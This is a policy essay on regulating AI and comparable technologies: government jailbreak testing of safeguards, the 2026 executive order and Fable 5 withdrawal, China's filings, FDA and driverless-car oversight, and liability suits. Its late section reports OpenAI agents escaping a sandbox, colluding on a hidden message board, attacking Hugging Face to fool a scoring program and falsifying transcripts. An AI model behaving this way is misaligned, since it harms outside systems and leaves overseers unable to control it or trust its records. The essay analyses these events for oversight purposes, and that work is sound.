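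The British institute spent months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to non-public internal details. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its engineering, its policy enforcement and how it trained its filters.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that block help with weapons. The testers found several ways around them, including a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests. Anthropic said the discovery led it to restructure its safeguards instead of only fixing that vulnerability.

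These cases are good evidence that government testing can work, because they link specific findings to specific repairs. But the accounts come from the companies, which would be less likely to publicise a warning they had ignored. The accounts also don't show how often government testers miss problems.

Safeguards have improved since these tests began, though testing may not be the reason. The British institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

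### The 2026 executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. Officials in an administration that had mostly dismissed the security risks of AI began to consider mandatory reviews like those for new drugs, according to Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. President Trump settled on a voluntary scheme, which he set out on 2 June in Executive Order 14409. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process along these lines:

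1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
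4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences early.

The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order says nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

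The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model whose only danger was that it could help make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition, though CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

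The administration said on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but there is much less reason to hide the timetable or how officials reach a decision.

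### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power instead.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
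| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so the ban cut off access for everyone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), the government had never before gone so far to restrict foreign access to an American company's models.

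Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

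Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a vaguer goal than fixing a flaw.

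The Trump administration and Anthropic had already clashed over military uses of AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, alleging illegal retaliation. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the June directive, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the administration was worried about more than one company. But the government explained so little that outsiders couldn't rule out a political motive.

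Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a "transparent, fair, clear" process for using it. OpenAI also wanted a codified process instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) what standards and legal authority it was using, and how a company could contest a decision.

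Testing before release didn't prevent the dispute, because nobody had agreed in advance which results would justify stopping a release. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first. A regulator could use a scale like this but would need to do the scoring itself.

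### China's assessment before launch

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this to most public chatbots. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its service against a government standard, or pays an outside firm to do so.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
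3. Provincial officials review the file, question the model themselves and pass the case to the national regulator.
4. If the national regulator accepts the filing, the service gets a number, which the company must display.

A product that only uses another company's filed model can register locally through a simpler process. The regulator had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and 346 by March 2025.

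The authorities issued the standard in 2024 and made it a national standard in 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Under the 2024 version, at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

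These are pass marks, which American law lacks. However, the 2024 version has no separate test for dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with weapons, and only tells companies to pay attention to them. The rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, which leaves out most internal use.

The evidence that testing has an effect is clearest for political content. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were questioning models on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one AI company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed only after months of guesswork and adjustment.

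CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot is subject to these rules, suggests that the rules do less to reduce other dangers. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often. CAISI tested downloaded models without the public service's filters, and as an American agency it isn't a neutral judge of Chinese competitors. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a company can satisfy China's rules without making the underlying model resistant to misuse.

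### Proposals for a power to block releases

Several American proposals would make testing compulsory or let the government stop a release:

| Proposal | Who would test | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican | The NSA, for 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days | Failure to implement the NSA's recommendations |
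| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal | The Department of Energy | Failure to take part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day |
| Plan under discussion in the Senate in September | Auditors sent by the commerce secretary | A process involving the federal courts |

The details come from MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day, so a penalty of $1 million a day would not deter it much. Gottheimer introduced his bill on 10 November, and it is with two House committees. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. By 1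 October, a Republican objection had blocked another AI safety bill, Senator Mark Warner's (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

A voluntary scheme has the least influence over developers that refuse to take part, and their models may be the ones that most need testing. Review before release matters most when a mistake can't be undone, as is the case once people have downloaded a model's weights. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but don't have the capacity or security clearances to replace a government review.

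Government review could delay a model's release. Gottheimer's bill would limit a review to 60 days and let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. But the bill also covers substantial modifications, so a broad reading of "substantial" could hold up many routine updates. Delay can also harm security, because defenders have to wait for the model too. The senators' letter says that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. It notes that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June directive, though the rise may have had other causes.

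The routine wait for a review can cost more than reviewers' mistaken objections. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government reviews 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. Reviewers catch 4 of those and wrongly object to 10 safe ones. If each dangerous model would have done $1 billion of harm and each mistaken objection costs $100 million, the review saves $4 billion and loses $1 billion. But if the wait also costs $30 million per model, the total for all 100 is $3 billion, which cancels the remaining benefit. A government could therefore gain a lot by reviewing only the few models with a realistic chance of being dangerous.

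The NSA has deep expertise in cyberattacks but probably less in biology, which the bill also asks it to assess. Political loyalty tests can make the shortage of experts worse. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. If reviewers are too few or too inexperienced, the rule that allows a model to be released once the deadline passes could turn the review into a formality.

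Officials can't publish a method for getting past a model's safeguards, but the developer needs a description of the flaw to fix or dispute it. The government could give the developer the full evidence in confidence and publish the legal basis for its decision, the general type of danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction. The June directive to Anthropic cited national security authorities, but the government described its evidence only verbally.

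**Political misuse.** A government that can block a model for helping hackers might also block one for criticising the government, as China's rules allow. It could also favour companies that support it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations, but that such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism". A statute could limit the grounds to a short list of physical and cyber dangers and let the company appeal to a court, as the Senate negotiators have discussed. Abuse would still be possible, but the risk also exists under current law, since the June directive shows that the executive can already withdraw a model without these protections.

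Even a well-designed review before release would come too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. To prevent them, the government would have to set conditions for the tests themselves.

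## Approvals, permits and recalls for medical software and driverless cars

An American company needs an agency's permission to sell software that looks for tumours in X-rays or to run driverless taxis in California. Regulators have been able to refuse or withdraw permission for these products for years, so the products have a much longer regulatory record than frontier models.

### How medical software reaches the market

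The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes for medical devices, a category that includes much medical software:

- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.
- **De Novo review**, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on an earlier one.
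- **Premarket approval**, for the riskiest devices, such as many implants. The maker usually needs clinical trials.

Nearly all AI devices take the first route, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025). This route doesn't require a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients while doctors use the device, so makers can often rely on tests with stored scans.

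Suppose one company's software finds 90% of lung tumours in stored scans. A regulator clears a second company's software, which finds 89%, because it resembles the first, and then a third's, which finds 88%, because it resembles the second. Each comparison may be reasonable, but none of the three companies has checked whether patients do better when doctors use the software. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how gaps in the evidence pass along such chains, and the figures in its title suggest how common those gaps are.

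Software also changes after clearance. Since December 2022, the law has let a maker ask for advance approval of changes through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the changes, how the maker will test each one, and what could go wrong. The maker of the tumour software might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it still finds 90% of tumours in a fixed set of 1,000 scans. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release that version without another application. Using the software to look for a different disease would need a new review.

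### Recalls of AI devices

A recall often means a correction, such as a software update, and the product can stay in use. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues checked the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, which led to 109 recalls.

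About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the figure for 510(k) devices in general. This may be partly because so many AI devices were new. A device cleared in early 2024, for example, could only have had an early recall by November. But after accounting for how long each device had been on sale, the study still found that makers recalled about 3.4% of devices in the first year, compared with 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Newness alone therefore doesn't explain the early recalls, which suggest that the FDA's review misses faults that ordinary use soon reveals.

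Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if makers recalled 4% of validated devices, they would recall about 10% of the others. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

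A later study makes the case for clinical validation look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices from the same FDA list. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. After adjusting for differences like this, the researchers estimated that a typical device without a clinical study had a 4.9% chance of a recall in its first year, compared with 3.7% for one with a study. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap almost entirely.

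Neither study can show whether a stricter route would have led to fewer recalls, because nearly all the devices took the same one. Recalls also leave out harm that nobody notices. For example, if the software misses a tumour that a tired radiologist might also have missed, the hospital may never suspect the software.

### What the FDA stopped reviewing in 2026

Some software that advises doctors was already exempt from FDA review, mainly if it didn't analyse medical images and the doctor could check the reasons for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA widened the exemption. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the agency will no longer enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Nixon Peabody (2026), another law firm, adds that the software must not be intended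 for time-critical decisions.

The FDA also exempted some wearable sensors that make no medical claims. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that the agency relaxed enforcement for certain prediction software and withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

The agency did this without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, however, argues that the updates are not a wholesale revision. Software that reads X-rays, for example, still needs clearance. The exemption for single recommendations is sensible when there is only one good treatment, since a list of worse options wouldn't help anyone. But the exemption relies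 on doctors to check the recommendation, and a doctor in a hurry may accept it without checking.

### California's permits and federal crash reports

In California, driverless taxis need permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. A DMV permit covers only the conditions the company applied for, such as particular areas, and the company must apply again to expand. For the commission's approval, the company writes a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how passengers can reach a person for help.

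Splitting oversight between agencies can frustrate critics. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and had argued that local governments should have a say. The commission's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that local control was a question for a different proceeding.

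California's DMV tightened its rules for driverless cars in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. It must also submit a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case.

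The required 50,000 miles are enough to identify only very dangerous cars. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car twice as dangerous as a human driver would have about a two-in-three chance of completing the 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car ten times as dangerous would have about a 15% chance. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case beforehand and on monitoring afterwards.

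The federal government doesn't approve car designs before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the taxi company Cruise describes the version in force in 2023, which gave companies one day to report certain crashes and required an update on the tenth day. Companies must describe in the reports what happened before, during and after the crash.

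### The Cruise case

In August 2023, California let General Motors' subsidiary Cruise run its driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. Weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after two incidents, including a collision with a fire engine, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*.

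On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

Cruise met several agencies the next day. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video its officials saw ended at the first stop, and that Cruise didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the DMV everything. NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, but Cruise's written report that day and its ten-day update both left out the dragging.

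On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. It soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Newsday.

The penalties came much later:

| Date | Penalty or payment |
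|---|---|
| June 2024 | $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withheld information |
| September 2024 | $1.5 million to NHTSA, with two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, with a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge |

The fines add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist (2024). The suspension probably hurt the company more than the fines did, because it stopped the driverless service that Cruise was trying to build into a business. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the taxis, citing the time and resources they would need. The announcement came 14 months after the collision, so the suspension may have been only part of the reason.

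A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and did not conclude that the company had intentionally misled regulators, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). The firm found that staff had tried to play the full video, that a bad internet connection kept freezing it, and that they then said nothing about what officials had probably missed. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* credits the company for cooperating and publishing the law firm's findings, but those findings were milder than what Cruise later admitted to prosecutors.

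Cruise would have found it hard to hide the dragging for long, because it happened on a city street, the victim survived, and several agencies had received different versions of the evidence and could compare them.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its own comparison with human drivers, based on the crashes it must report to NHTSA. Its researchers adjust the human figures for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published an outside analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers used the federal crash reports but decided for themselves which crashes a person would have reported to the police.

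| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| All injury crashes, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Another measure | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that a person would have reported to the police |

The two groups' agreement on injuries is reassuring because they made different adjustments, but both relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. The mileage is unlikely to be wrong by enough to matter, because Waymo would have to overstate it more than fivefold to erase the difference in injury crashes. There is much less evidence on deaths, because American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles and would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

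IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Cruise or any other company, because federal rules don't require companies to disclose their mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily. Without mileage, crash counts can be misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, but that its crash rate per mile has been falling. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, which should allow comparisons between Waymo and its competitors there.

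### Recalls of a car with a good record

Waymo has nevertheless recalled most or all of its fleet several times since December 2025:

| Date | Fault | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | About 3,000 |
| May 2026 | Driving into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
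| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

Waymo's freeway fault shows how a company's own fix can fail. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, issued the June recall after 13 incidents, and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports three more closed-lane incidents on 9 November. Two days later, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too.

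None of the incidents behind the November freeway recall caused a collision, so a count of crashes would not include them. Waymo's human benchmarks also exclude freeways. A car can therefore be much safer than a human driver on average and still have a dangerous fault in one situation. Regulators were right to act on the fault without waiting for it to kill a construction worker.

The school bus recall may have failed as well. It followed a federal investigation, and NHTSA has since opened another because most of the incidents took place after the supposed fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency is also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo says that its car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that an attentive human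 driver would have hit the child harder.

### How much the regulators contributed

Most of Waymo's safety in everyday driving probably comes from its own engineering. Cruise had the same permit and reporting requirements in San Francisco, but those requirements didn't make its cars respond properly to a person underneath. Waymo also does well in Arizona, where the rules are much lighter than California's. Its figures show 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco.

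That comparison can't rule out an effect from California's permits. Waymo uses much the same software in California and Phoenix, so anything it improved to satisfy the California DMV would also have helped people in Phoenix. The company may also have been more careful from the start because it knew the state could stop its service, and nobody can observe how it would have behaved otherwise.

Particular decisions show the regulators' contribution more clearly. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road when the company's account of the collision couldn't be trusted, and kept Waymo off freeways when Waymo's repair didn't work. The federal reporting order also gave IIHS the crash data it needed to check Waymo's claims. California has required crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, but the federal order is the only source of national data.

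### Whether the same approach could work for general models

**Regulators can count some harms.** A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report. Some errors by general models are also countable. A regulator could have accountants check 10,000 answers from a tax chatbot and record the serious mistakes. This wouldn't work for catastrophes, which are so rare that a few years without one wouldn't prove much. Regulators would have to count warning signs instead, as the DMV did with construction zones, and these are useful only if developers report them. The Cruise case had outside witnesses, but an incident inside an AI laboratory may not.

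Human drivers are a good benchmark for driverless cars because governments have collected crash statistics for decades. Regulators could similarly compare a tax chatbot with human accountants. But no human profession provides a benchmark for how often a model can acceptably escape its developer's control or help strangers make biological weapons. Comparing a new model with the previous one, as a 510(k) application does with medical devices, would work badly if the new model had gained a dangerous ability. Advance plans for software changes have a similar problem, because developers often can't predict what a larger model will be able to do.

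California approves a driverless taxi for particular roads and conditions, and the FDA reviews a medical device for its intended use. A general-purpose AI model can give tax advice, write software and discuss chest pain, so a regulator could more easily approve one of these uses than the whole model. However, a developer can avoid much medical regulation by not marketing its chatbot for diagnosis, even if patients use it that way.

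Waymo owns its fleet, so it could apply an interim fix for flooded roads to every car without contacting individual owners, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can act just as quickly. Anthropic, for example, disabled Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. Neither a developer nor a regulator can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Medical recalls fall between these cases, since 108 of the 182 that Lee and colleagues counted were still unresolved when the study ended.

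The DMV could also ban Waymo from freeways and leave the rest of its service running. A regulator could similarly order the developer of a general model to block help with cyberattacks, but that restriction would be less reliable than the freeway ban because users often find ways around a model's filters.

California requires a company to get a permit before testing a self-driving car on public roads, even with a human behind the wheel, because the car can hurt people long before it carries paying passengers. This requirement would transfer well to frontier AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, but American developers need no comparable permit to test a frontier model that might reach outside systems.

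## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

OpenAI didn't need permission to run the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the legal response came afterwards, in subpoenas and lawsuits. Courts can act without a special AI law because general duties, such as taking reasonable care and not misleading customers, already apply to AI companies. But a claimant has to fit the harm into an established kind of claim, and some AI harms don't fit any of them well.

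### What a claimant has to prove

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | A common difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | The company owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and caused harm as a result | Few settled practices show what reasonable care is |
| **Product liability** | A product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused injury or damage | Courts may not treat software, or what a chatbot writes, as a product |
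| **Deceptive practices** | The company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important | A company that says little gives a court little to examine |
| **Public nuisance** | The company substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares | The harm may have fallen on one victim and not on the public |

Judges often decide what reasonable care means by weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent, a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In the earlier worked example, raising a developer's safety spending from $3 million to $9 million cut expected harm by $15 million. A court that knew those numbers would find the developer negligent for spending only $3 million.

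Product liability is usually strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. In a design case, though, the claimant often has to show that a safer design was feasible, which can come close to proving carelessness. Claimants tend to plead several legal theories at once. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, combines product liability, negligence and unfair competition. If the judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the other claims can continue.

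The accounting firm with the faulty chatbot may have none of these options. American courts generally don't let one party to a contract sue the other for negligence or product liability over purely financial losses. The firm would have to rely on its contract, which may limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid.

### How the threat changes conduct

The developer in the worked example spends $3 million on care because it expects to pay only $160 million of the $1 billion in harm that an accident would cause. That calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the developer can spend $9 million on care and owe nothing if an accident happens anyway. With only $160 million at stake, it would still spend $3 million, because that plus the risk of a lawsuit costs it $7 million on average, compared with $9 million for full care.

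But if it expected to pay 250, its cheapest careless option would cost 9, the same as being careful, and if it expected to pay more than 250, it would prefer to be careful. Under strict liability, a developer that expected to pay 250 would spend only 4. So a negligence rule can get a company to take the right level of care even if it would pay for only a quarter of the harm, provided the court knows that 9 is the right amount to spend. If the company thinks a judge would accept 4, it will spend 4.

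Lawsuits also expose internal documents. Managers who expect a court to read their memos have a reason to run tests rather than skip them, but they may also avoid putting skipped tests in writing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

For the July test of its models' hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

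Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

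OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the group.

METR took no payment, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their findings are still incomplete as evidence for a court because they leave out earlier incidents during training, and so can't settle whether OpenAI ignored warning signs. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, so a court shouldn't assume that an AI company's logs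 accurately record what its agents did.

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, indicated that it wouldn't sue, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI instead on 29 September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) explains that LASST is using California's Unfair Competition Law to invoke a state law against intentionally accessing computers without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

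LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI faces two obstacles. The first is intent, since OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company meant to break into Hugging Face. The second is that private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives LASST some support on this point.

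State governments don't have to show a loss of their own. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general told Altman in a letter that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California began its own investigation soon after.

### California v. OpenAI

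On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. OpenAI disputes the case.

**Unfair competition.** The law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Much of the state's argument is that OpenAI's conduct didn't match its public statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. He alleges that it actually broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

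In its public nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies were liable for promoting lead paint, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it considered nuisance law a poor substitute for regulation.

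I think the deception part of the first claim is safer than the nuisance claim. To show deception, the state has to compare specific statements with specific conduct, and it doesn't have to find a customer who lost money. To show nuisance, it has to persuade a judge that a series of intrusions into particular systems amounts to an injury to the public.

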